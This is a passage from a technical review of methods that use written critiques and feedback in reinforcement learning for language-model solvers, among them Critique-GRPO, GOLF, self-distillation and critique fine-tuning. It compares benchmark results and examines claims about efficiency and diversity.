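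The original recipe may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. Xi and colleagues first taught their solver to use critiques and then ran several rounds of fine-tuning, and neither paper mentions these steps in its version. But a gap of five to eight points is large, and extra rounds wouldn't fully remove GRPO's advantages. GRPO learns from wrong answers, and it updates the model after every batch, so the updated model writes the next answers.

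Fine-tuning on revisions after reinforcement learning recovers only part of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until it stopped improving, collected critiques and revisions of its remaining failures, and fine-tuned it on the correct revisions. This raised the average from 41.2% to 43.2%, 3.9 points below Critique-GRPO. But Critique-GRPO used different optimization settings from the GRPO run, which could explain some of the gap.

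The method also improved on GRPO for other sizes of model, from 24.8% to 29.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 73.7% to 77.6% for Qwen3-32B.

### Which parts of Critique-GRPO help

To find out where the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Addition | Average | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 | – |
| No penalty for drifting from the reference model | 42.7 | +1.5 |
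| Critiques, with one random revision | 43.3 | +0.6 |
| Preference for correct revisions | 44.0 | +0.7 |
| Shaping term | 47.1 | +3.1 |

The second row's scores match Dr. GRPO's on all eight benchmarks, so the two are probably the same run. This makes Dr. GRPO the right baseline for judging critiques, which reduces the gain to be explained from 5.9 points to 4.4.

Shaping accounts for 3.1 of the 4.4. It acts only on revisions, so its gain depends on them, but the revisions didn't need to come from a critic. The missing experiment would apply the same shaping to correct answers from another source, such as extra samples or a stronger model.

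A related experiment varied only what the solver read before revising. A seven-token statement that its answer was incorrect led to an average of 44.6%, 2.0 points above Dr. GRPO. Adding the correct final answer raised the average to 45.3%, and a full critique raised it to 47.1%, 2.5 points above the bare statement. The gains were similar for Qwen3-8B, where the bare statement added 1.6 points over Dr. GRPO and the full critique added another 2.2.

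The bare statement did better than one might expect, given that only about 2% of revisions were correct when the same group tested it on questions that a fully trained solver had failed four times. Early in training, though, the solver can still get many of its failed questions right, and it gets up to seven more tries at each. Plain GRPO gives no extra tries, so part of the gain may come from them.

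Longer critiques didn't help. When GPT-4o wrote critiques of about 2,080 tokens instead of 680, the average score fell from 47.1% to 46.0%. Misleading critiques, created by swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions, made training unstable and lowered performance.

All these averages depend heavily on a few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, yet each counts as much in the average as a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO answered nine more AMC questions and two more AIME questions than Dr. GRPO. Those eleven questions account for 3.7 points of the 4.4-point gain in the average. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 1.0 point. With Qwen3-8B, seven AMC and AIME questions account for 2.5 points of the 3.8-point gain, and the average gain on the other six benchmarks was 1.7 points.

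This matters even more for the ablation, where adding critiques led to five more correct answers on AMC. Those answers added 1.6 points to the overall average, while the average over the other seven benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. The overall gain of 0.6 points is too fragile to show that critiques helped at that step. Even for shaping, seven more correct AMC answers account for 2.2 of the 3.1 points gained.

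The same weakness affects the paper's most striking number, the 16.7-point improvement over GRPO on AIME 2024 that the abstract reports for self-critique. In self-critique, Qwen3-8B critiques its own answers with the correct answer in view. But the detailed results show 60.0% for self-critique and 50.0% for GRPO, a difference of 10 points, or three questions. A graph elsewhere in the paper gives 66.7% for self-critique, which would explain the 16.7 points. That score probably comes from a test that sampled each word at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

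The average over all eight benchmarks, which is more informative, was 68.1% with self-critique and 68.3% with GPT-4o's critiques, so a stronger critic added almost nothing once the model could see the correct answer.

### Learning from several failures at once

In Critique-GRPO, each revision starts from one failed answer and its critique. GOLF, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, puts all the failed answers from a group into one prompt, each followed by its critique. The solver then writes eight new answers that can combine the sound parts of several attempts.

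In one example, the task is to give ten reasons why AI should not replace humans. The solver writes four lists. One critique points out a stray "sj" in the text, another an unexplained reference to "hallway corridor" problems, and another the omission of job losses. Several also point out overlapping reasons. The pooled revision removes the errors, separates the overlapping points, and adds a reason about unemployment and inequality.

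GOLF uses a revision only when the group's average reward is below a threshold, by default 1/N for N answers. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, an average below 1/8 means that every answer failed, so the condition is the same as in Critique-GRPO. GOLF then replaces a random failed answer with a randomly chosen successful revision. It also gives extra weight to unfamiliar words, using a similar shaping term.

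GOLF also trains the solver to revise. The eight first answers and the eight revisions form separate groups, each with its own average, and the solver learns from both. Better revisions should supply better examples for the groups that fail. On a revision test with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that met every requirement from 24.3% with GRPO to 28.4%. When the solver was given a checklist of what to fix, the share rose from 42.8% with GRPO to 57.1%. Huang and colleagues don't report a version of GOLF without training on revisions, so the effect of that training on first answers is unknown.

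### GOLF with and without an answer key

The feedback in GOLF depends on the task. For mathematics, it consists only of the correct answer and a statement that the solver's answer is wrong, because Huang and colleagues consider step-by-step critiques too hard to get right. The prompt includes an instruction not to work backwards from the correct answer. For instruction following, a program checks each requirement and converts the result to text, for example that a response has too few different words. For open-ended requests, Qwen3-235B compares the response with one by GPT-4o to determine the reward, and writes a critique that must not mention the comparison.

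The table shows average scores over three mathematics competitions, two instruction-following benchmarks and six measures of open-ended writing and conversation.

| Task and solver | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| Instruction following, Qwen3-4B | 58.9 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| Instruction following, Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
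| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 40.9 | 50.2 |
| Open-ended, Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

GOLF led in every row, usually by two or three points. The mathematics results don't show that critiques in the usual sense help, since the solver never read an explanation of its mistakes. Showing only the failed attempts, without the correct answer, lowered the 8B model's average from 60.3% to 58.1%, still slightly above GRPO.

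On programming problems, where the feedback consists of error messages and failed tests, GOLF reached 47.7%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO.

Part of the much larger gain for Llama on open-ended tasks comes from one unusual score, GOLF's length-corrected result on AlpacaEval. This benchmark of general requests reports how often a judge prefers a model's response, both as a plain rate and corrected for length. The correction lowered the scores of the other trained Llama models but raised GOLF's from 53.4% to 69.7%. Without the corrected score, GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO shrinks from 9.3 points to 5.9.

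That score also enters the ablations, so the following averages leave out AlpacaEval altogether. They cover four other measures of Llama's open-ended responses:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO with 8 answers per request | 37.7 |
| GRPO with 16 answers per request | 39.7 |
| GOLF | 44.5 |
| GOLF, but fine-tuning on the revisions | 35.4 |
| GOLF, but adding a revision to every group | 34.8 |

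GOLF generates sixteen responses per request, eight of them revisions, so GRPO with sixteen is the fair comparison. The extra samples account for 2.0 of the 6.8 points between GOLF and ordinary GRPO. (The critic's computation comes on top of that.)

In GOLF, adding a revision to every group did worse than not using critiques at all, perhaps because the solver had to imitate revisions even where its own answers already gave it enough to learn from. Fine-tuning on the revisions also did worse than GRPO. This fits the results with an answer key, where fine-tuning on revisions was far less effective than using them inside reinforcement learning.

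Critiques helped more than the other failed attempts in these open-ended tasks. Removing the critiques lowered the average score by 6.1 points, while removing the other attempts lowered it by 2.3 points. These averages cover the three measures that Huang and colleagues report for both ablations, again excluding AlpacaEval.

### Other ways to learn from a failed group

A very good critique creates a new problem for GRPO. If all eight answers are wrong before the critique and all eight are right after it, the rewards within each group are equal, so the solver learns nothing from either group. Critique-GRPO and GOLF avoid this by mixing a revision with the failed answers. MulFeRL, the method of Li and colleagues, compares the two groups directly.

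When every answer in a group is wrong, MulFeRL summarises the failures in a single piece of feedback that states the main issue and gives steps to fix it. It places this feedback at the start of the solver's reasoning and has the solver answer again. If all the new answers are wrong, it repeats this until at least one is right or it reaches the round limit. If some are right and some wrong, it trains the solver on the new group with GRPO. If all are right, it pairs them with the wrong answers from the previous round and trains the solver to prefer the right ones.

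MulFeRL reached an average of 46.3% on the eight benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.8% for Critique-GRPO and 39.6% for GRPO in the same experiments. Li and colleagues attribute part of this gain to using feedback only on failed groups, and say that earlier methods applied it too widely. That criticism fits the pseudocode in the Critique-GRPO paper but not the description in that paper's main text.

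A method can also learn from a failed group without any correct revision. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports a pilot in which Olmo-3-7B-Think critiqued its own wrong answers with a verified solution in view. The critique located the error, and the words in that passage got a negative advantage while the sound steps before it got a balancing positive one. The model had solved none of the pilot's four logic puzzles, which involve people who always lie or always tell the truth, in 64 tries. After 30 training steps, ordinary GRPO had solved one puzzle by chance, and the critique method had solved two of the other three. With four puzzles and one run per method, this shows only that such learning is possible.

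In *iGRPO* (2026), the solver writes several drafts and then tries to improve on the one with the highest reward, without any critiques. The paper reports consistent gains over Critique-GRPO. It argues that writing critiques takes up capacity that the model could use for solving problems, while the reward improves the critiques only indirectly. That argument applies to models that critique themselves, but less to a solver with a separate critic. When every draft is wrong, the solver has to improve on a wrong draft with no indication of what to change.

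### Critique-GRPO in other groups' experiments

Critique-GRPO's advantage has been smaller whenever other researchers tested it. With Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured a 5.9-point lead over GRPO, while Li and colleagues measured 3.3 points on the same benchmarks. Li and colleagues averaged five runs per benchmark, which makes scores on the small competition benchmarks less erratic. In their tests, Critique-GRPO led Dr. GRPO by 2.8 points overall and by 2.0 on the six larger benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues' figures give 1.0. The smaller overall lead is therefore spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

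In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Critique-GRPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the 4B model and 0.2 points lower with the 8B model. Their version used only the correct answer as feedback, so the result isn't evidence against full critiques.

Xu and colleagues included Critique-GRPO in their tests of how solvers respond to uninformative comments on a first answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

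| Training | 4B, first answer | 4B, after comment | 9B, first answer | 9B, after comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| Critique-GRPO | 39.0 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 48.9 |

Critique-GRPO did worse than GRPO on first answers but better after a comment. The solver therefore seems to have got better at rechecking its work, though not at answering unaided. ReCrit, which rewards that rechecking directly, did much better after comments.

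Each of these groups tested Critique-GRPO against its own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' tests of GRPO, so Critique-GRPO's true advantage probably lies between the original result and the later ones.

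## Training the model to do without its critic

A user who asks a trained model a question usually gets its first answer, with no critic to improve it. But when training rewards both the first answer and the revision, the model mostly learns to use critiques rather than to give better first answers.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a solver, with Qwen3-235B as its critic. The critic is given the problem and the solution but no answer key, and it ends each critique with a verdict. One task was Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. GRPO on single answers raised the solver's accuracy from 5.8% to 37.3%. GRPO on both the first answer and the revision after a critique raised accuracy to 63.6% on revisions but only 35.2% on first answers.

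The model writes its revision in response to a prompt that contains the critique. Rewarding a good revision makes it more likely given that prompt, but does little to make it more likely as a first answer.

### Training the first answer to match the revision

Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, applies the update to the prompt without the critique. The solver writes a first answer y to question x, reads the critique c and writes a revision y′. The update then changes the probability of y′ given x alone, following

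A · ∇ log π(y′ | x),

where A is the revision's advantage. The revision prompt asks for a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt, so that y′ makes sense as a first answer. Critique-GRPO and GOLF also train on revisions without the critique in the prompt, but they normally add only one revision to a group of failed answers. Self-distillation uses all the revisions, so it needs a baseline to compare them with.

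The usual baseline in GRPO would be the average reward of the revisions. But as with first answers, a group gives no update if all N revisions are right or all are wrong. With p as the success rate of the revisions, p^N + (1 − p)^N is again the share of such groups. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate of the revisions | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that give no update | 0.8% | 17% | 66% | 92% |

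Once most revisions succeed, a better critic therefore teaches the solver less, even if all its first answers are still wrong.

To avoid this, Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers:

Aᵢ = r(y′ᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ r(yⱼ).

If one of eight first answers is right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 instead of 0. When the revisions are reliable, the advantages shrink only as the first answers become reliable too. On the hardest questions, where every first answer is wrong, the baseline is zero, so correct revisions get +1, wrong ones get 0, and the solver learns only from the correct ones.

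Another option would be to subtract each attempt's own first reward, r(y′ᵢ) − r(yᵢ). The difference is zero whenever both answers are right, so the solver would learn nothing from those revisions. A single reward is also a noisier baseline than an average.

A further difficulty is that the solver wrote y′ with the critique in view, while the update treats it as an answer to x alone. The standard correction multiplies the update by an importance weight,

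w = π(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x, y, c),

which is a product of one ratio per token. Small differences multiply quickly over a long text. On AIME 2024, the log ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 over a whole revision, so the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 10⁶². With weights this extreme, a handful of samples would determine the whole update.

Song and colleagues therefore drop the weights. This biases the update, which pulls the solver towards text it wrote with help instead of following the exact gradient of its first-answer accuracy. In their experiments, the bias did less harm than the noise. Versions with clipped weights were unstable, and the first-answer baseline beat the usual one. Fine-tuning on correct revisions also did worse, as it had in the comparisons with Critique-GRPO.

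### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modelling, keeps GRPO on both turns and also trains the solver to write the critic's text. It adds the loss

−λ log π(c | x, y), with λ = 0.2.

Xi and colleagues trained their critic with a loss of this kind, but here the solver itself learns to write critiques. Every failed attempt comes with a critique, so the solver can learn even from a question it gets wrong in both turns.

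Rewards provide much less information when the solver rarely succeeds. If a share ε of attempts is correct, estimating even one component of the reward gradient can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. Llama started at 0.1% on Binary Matrix, a task about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, so it would need about a thousand attempts. Song and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that critiques can carry information about features that the rare successes hardly reveal. Their analysis assumes that all attempts come from the untrained solver, and it doesn't prove that accuracy must rise.

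A solver that can write critiques can also criticise and revise its own answers at inference, without a second model. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, and accuracy levelled off after a few. Rewarding the solver's critiques when they led to successful revisions made little difference on the mathematics problems, but adding the prediction loss clearly increased the gain from self-critique.

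### Why puzzles gained more than mathematics

The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct. For the two mathematics tests, the solver trained on a separate set of 17,000 competition problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Matching revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
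| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Two-turn GRPO is the fairest baseline because it also had critiques and revisions. Both new methods more than doubled its score on two of the puzzles. On Binary Matrix, two-turn GRPO reached 95.0% by itself, an exception the paper doesn't explain. On MATH500, the gains were 2.5 and 4.4 points. On AIME, the 3-point lead over one-turn GRPO is less than one question out of 30.

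Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training and test questions match. The same program generated the 19,800 training puzzles and the 200 test puzzles of each kind, so a solver that learns one sound procedure can use it on all of them. In Shortest Path, the solver must find a route through a grid with blocked cells. Under ordinary GRPO, it got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. In one such attempt, it claimed it couldn't move down, although the cell below was open. The critique corrected this and recommended checking all four directions from every visited cell, which is good advice for any grid. In an example from late in training, the solver checked neighbouring cells one after another in its first answer and found a route.

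A critic's advice on a math problem often applies only to that problem. In one example, the solver had to find the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2007. It correctly chose one 38 and 1,969 ones, but added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. The critique gave the right total, 56,841, but this correction teaches the solver little about the next problem, which may need a different idea.

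The scores after a critique show how much the solver still depended on its critic. After training to predict critiques, a new critique raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves by only 3 points, from 88.0% to 91.0%. On MATH500 it raised accuracy by 20 points, from 56.7% to 77.1%. After two-turn GRPO, the corresponding gains were 28 and 17 points. So the solver learned to do without its critic on the puzzles but not on mathematics. (The solver that Xi and colleagues trained with a critic in the loop gained almost nothing from it afterwards, but that critic was far weaker.)

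The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. But the critiques in the two examples above reveal the solution, and the one for the grid lists the whole route. Some of the solver's improvement may therefore come from answers worked out by a model 29 times its size. The study doesn't compare its methods with training directly on the critic's solutions.

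As in self-training, a response can reach the correct answer even when reasoning is missing. In one Knights and Knaves revision, the solver writes that it will build a truth table and test for contradictions, does neither, and then gives an answer that fits all five statements. Self-distillation would train the solver to write this kind of text as its first answer.

### Critiques as the only training data

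Training a model to write critiques can help it solve problems, even without reinforcement learning or revisions. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 answers from a web-based collection of mostly mathematical questions, judging about 56% correct. The researchers fine-tuned models to write these critiques, then tested them on solving problems directly.

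They also fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions. Xi and colleagues' work on self-training did not include this comparison. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After GPT-4o's solutions | After GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
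| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The teacher and the questions were the same, so the advantage must come from the form of the data. One plausible reason is that predicting a critique forces a model to work out whether each step is right, whereas it can imitate a solution more superficially. Shorter critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2%, so the critiques' greater length doesn't explain the result. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini brought it to 52.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o's solutions did.

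On five benchmarks, the same model averaged 50.2% after 8 GPU-hours of training on critiques, while SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning project, reached 50.9% after 1,152 GPU-hours. The comparison leaves out the computation GPT-4o used to write the critiques, and SimpleRL didn't need such a teacher for its reinforcement learning.

The quality of the critiques a model is trained on may also affect how well it guides revisions. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tuned critics on either their own critiques or DeepSeek-R1's. One round of correction raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 33.3% with critics trained on their own critiques and to 40.0% with those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, a difference of two questions.

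### Rescoring the old answer

Self-distillation can also work without a revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe SDPO, in which the solver reads its old attempt again with feedback f in the prompt. The advantage of the token at position t is

A_t = log [π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t is the text before it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage is about −2.1. If the feedback makes no difference, the advantage is zero. (The full method compares probabilities for many possible next tokens, not only the one in the attempt.)

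For example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one that uses a Python range ending at n + 1, which includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its code that sets the end of the range, and the probabilities of the rest hardly change. GRPO would have given every token of the attempt the same advantage. Rescoring the attempt is also much faster than writing a revision, because the model can process the whole attempt at once.

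On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged over each attempt, which removes the token-level information, so part of the benefit came from the feedback itself.

But the feedback was more than a critique, because the prompt contained error messages, failed tests and, where the group had one, a successful attempt at the same problem. In a shorter training run, test output alone led to 39.9%, successful attempts alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. No successful attempt is available when every answer in a group is wrong, which is when extra feedback would help GRPO most.

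SDPO depends on how well the solver can interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. But feedback doesn't always help a large model. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120B model learned to write fast code for graphics processors. Self-distillation reached 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it, and the version with feedback did worse in all three runs. The paper suggests that feedback may add little on tasks where the reward already measures small improvements.

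### When the model stops doubting itself

Training a model on text written with help can seriously harm its mathematical reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often writes words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" while it works. Its answers to 100 problems averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 such words. When the prompt included the full solution, its answers averaged about 1,900 tokens and nine such words.

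Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 written with the solution in view. The first set lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, and the second lowered it to 20.2%. Training on the second set had taught the model to write as confidently as if it already knew the answer. SDPO with full solutions as feedback had a similar effect, lowering the AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

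*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same pattern. Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% (five questions) to 3.3% (one question) after training on its own correct solutions without expressions of doubt.

These experiments used complete solutions, not critiques, but a critique that reveals the answer could have a similar effect. Song and colleagues even instruct the solver, in their revision prompt, to avoid phrases such as "Reexamining my earlier solution". Their Llama solver probably expressed little doubt to begin with. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, compared with 73% for DeepSeek's reasoning models and 96% for Qwen3. Self-distillation from critiques is therefore riskier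 for models that already check themselves.

### Writing the critic into the reasoning

A developer can also keep the doubts and corrections in the training text. In 2024, Xi and colleagues used critiques to write "self-talk", a single chain of thought in which the model reasons, finds an error and corrects it.

A self-talk chain starts as a solution with the critic's comment after each step. If the critic finds an error, the solver continues from that step and the critic comments on the new steps, until the critic finds no more errors. A language model then adds transitions, and a program discards chains with wrong final answers. Self-talk teaches the solver to recover from mistakes, whereas self-distillation teaches it to avoid them.

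Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 4,000 such examples from MATH. The table compares the percent accuracy of this approach with that of their two others, which also used only MATH for training.

| Method | Calls per answer | One answer | Vote of five | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 2 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| Self-talk | 1 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 31.3 |
| Separate critic | 3 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 35.9 |

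The separate critic did best for the same number of answers, and Xi and colleagues conclude that self-talk still lags behind. The gap nearly closes when we compare the methods by number of calls instead. Ten self-talk answers reached 31.3% with 10 calls, while five chains with the critic reached 32.2% with 15. But each self-talk answer is longer than an ordinary solution because it includes its own critiques and corrections, and the study doesn't report how much longer.

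Later work trains this behaviour more directly. *Stepwise Think-Critique*, by Xu, Lan and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train one model to alternate between reasoning and self-critique, with separate rewards for the two. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that learned to judge their own finished solutions also became better at catching and correcting errors while solving. Models trained only on solving improved little at verification.

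### Outside critics for models that check themselves

If a model already checks its own reasoning, another check by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and estimated how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until a verifier approved an answer. DeepSeek's reasoning models and Qwen3 gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to approve wrong answers that they or models in their family had given. The study measured only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether advice from another family helps similarly.

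The value of written feedback depends heavily on what the critic knows. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models up to five turns on 1,000 problems from mathematics, law and other fields. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. When the feedback listed the grading criteria that an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points to 98.4%. Such a list is close to an answer key, and Yen and colleagues found that a critic without the criteria added nothing to fresh attempts.

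The strongest models of 2026 can follow precise feedback almost perfectly, at least on simple tasks. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) asked 19 models to write texts with exact lengths, required words or limits on each sentence. A program reported every violation, and each model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model did so in 17.4%. Some of these texts were right at the first attempt, but models also differed widely when they revised the same drafts. On drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3 14B itself. The best models are now probably limited more by the quality of the feedback than by their ability to use it.

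Other work also suggests that external information matters more than another round of reflection. *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026) found that training with self-critique helped models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters most, and suggests that larger models already check themselves implicitly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares self-correction with external feedback on arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while external feedback improved results in every comparison. Some of that feedback came from known answers or programs that check a plan exactly.

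A reasoning model can therefore still gain from an outside critic that has information the model lacks, such as test results or grading criteria, or that has different blind spots. None of these studies tests the harder case, in which a critic with no privileged information writes advice on mathematics problems that a frontier model gets wrong.

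## Exploration efficiency and diversity of solutions

Xi and colleagues claim that a critic makes a solver's exploration more efficient and its solutions more diverse, and later papers make similar claims about critiques in reinforcement learning. But researchers use "efficient" and "diverse" to mean several different things, and a critic can improve one of them while making another worse.

### Four things called diversity

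Coverage is the share of training questions for which the solver has found at least one correct solution. The solver can learn only from covered questions.

Pass@k at large k measures nearly the same thing on test questions. It shows how many the trained model can solve at least once in a hundred or more attempts. At small k, it mostly follows ordinary accuracy.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next words. If two words each have a 50% chance, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. A model with entropy near zero writes almost the same text every time it gets the same prompt.

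The number of distinct methods is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "diverse solutions". To find the positive integers with (x + 2)² < 20, a solver can try x = 1, 2 and 3, or take the square root and get x + 2 < 4.47. A model that always tries values can write a hundred correct solutions in different words. Its pass@k on this question would be perfect and its entropy could be high, but it would have used only one method.

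Xi and colleagues use the mix of difficulty levels in the training data as evidence for diversity, a measure closest to coverage. They also report pass@k, mostly for small k. Zhang and colleagues (Critique-GRPO) and Huang and colleagues (GOLF) measure both entropy and pass@k at large k. None of the three groups counts distinct solution methods.

### What a critique could save in theory

The case for efficiency rests partly on Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, the argument about long solutions described earlier. If a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one sequence is right, a solver that learns only whether its final answer is correct may have to try all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences.

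A critique that locates the first error rules out far more. If the error is at step 4, the first three steps are right and the option chosen at step 4 is wrong. The solver keeps the three steps and tries another option at the fourth. It never needs more than four options at any of the ten steps, which gives 4 × 10 = 40 tries. (The exact worst case is 31, because three wrong options at a step leave only the right one.)

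The gap is this large because the solver in the proof has no information about which option is correct, whereas a trained model usually has some. The next table shows the average number of tries needed to complete ten steps if the solver picks each step correctly with a fixed probability and may repeat a rejected option.

| Chance of getting a step right | Tries with the final reward only | Tries if critiques locate the first error |
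|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 1,048,576 | 31 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 11 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Critiques save a very large number of tries when the solver is guessing, but almost none when it is usually right. Each critique also uses a call. At 80%, the solver makes 3.5 tries and gets 2.5 critiques, for a total of 6 calls, compared with 9.3 without critiques. At 95%, the critiques add more calls than they save. So the theory supports using critics on questions that are hard for the solver, but it doesn't show that they save calls in general.

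The proof also assumes that the critic always finds the first error and that the solver changes only the faulty step, but real models often fail at both. In the proof, revisions continue until the solution is right, whereas Critique-GRPO allows one revision per failed answer. For the solver that gets each step right 80% of the time, one revision after a perfect critique succeeds 24% of the time, compared with 11% for a fresh attempt. This gain is useful but far smaller than the difference between a million and 40.

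The proposition also treats each problem in isolation, although a model that learns a method on one problem can use it on others. Because the proposition allows only one right solution per problem, it can't show that critiques keep methods diverse. Under its assumptions, a critic that pushed every attempt towards the same correct solution would look perfectly efficient.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even the word "incorrect" narrows the search by a constant factor, but a reward of zero carries the same information.

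### Counting the whole cost of exploration

GOLF provides the clearest measurement of training efficiency. Huang and colleagues compared it on open-ended requests with a GRPO baseline that used the same judge. GOLF reached the baseline's final AlpacaEval score in 80 steps, 2.25 times faster than the baseline did. It was 2.3 times faster on WildBench and 2.1 times faster on Arena-Hard v2, two other benchmarks of general requests. The paper summarises this as a 2.2-fold improvement in sample efficiency.

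But each GOLF step uses 16 responses per request, twice as many as a baseline step. The AlpacaEval figures imply 180 steps for the baseline, or 180 × 8 = 1,440 responses for each place in the batch. GOLF took 80 steps, or 80 × 16 = 1,280 responses. It therefore saved 11% of the responses, compared with 56% of the steps.

The judge scores the revisions too, so the number of judge calls per step also doubles. The revision prompts are also long. On programming problems, Huang and colleagues report that GRPO needed 1.5 times as many steps as GOLF to reach the same score. If GOLF also doubled the number of answers per step there, it needed a third more answers than GRPO in total.

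GOLF still has an advantage, because it reached a higher final score than GRPO with 16 answers per request. The best measure of efficiency would be how soon GOLF passed that stronger baseline, but the paper gives only the baseline's final scores.

Zhang and colleagues claim efficiency in data rather than steps. Critique-GRPO brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 84.2% on MATH500 with 4,000 training problems, while three published models trained with numerical rewards on 46,000 problems reached 76.0% to 81.4%. But in the same paper, going from 4,000 problems to 32,000 barely improved Qwen2.5-7B's best accuracy under ordinary GRPO, so the other three models might have done about as well with 4,000.

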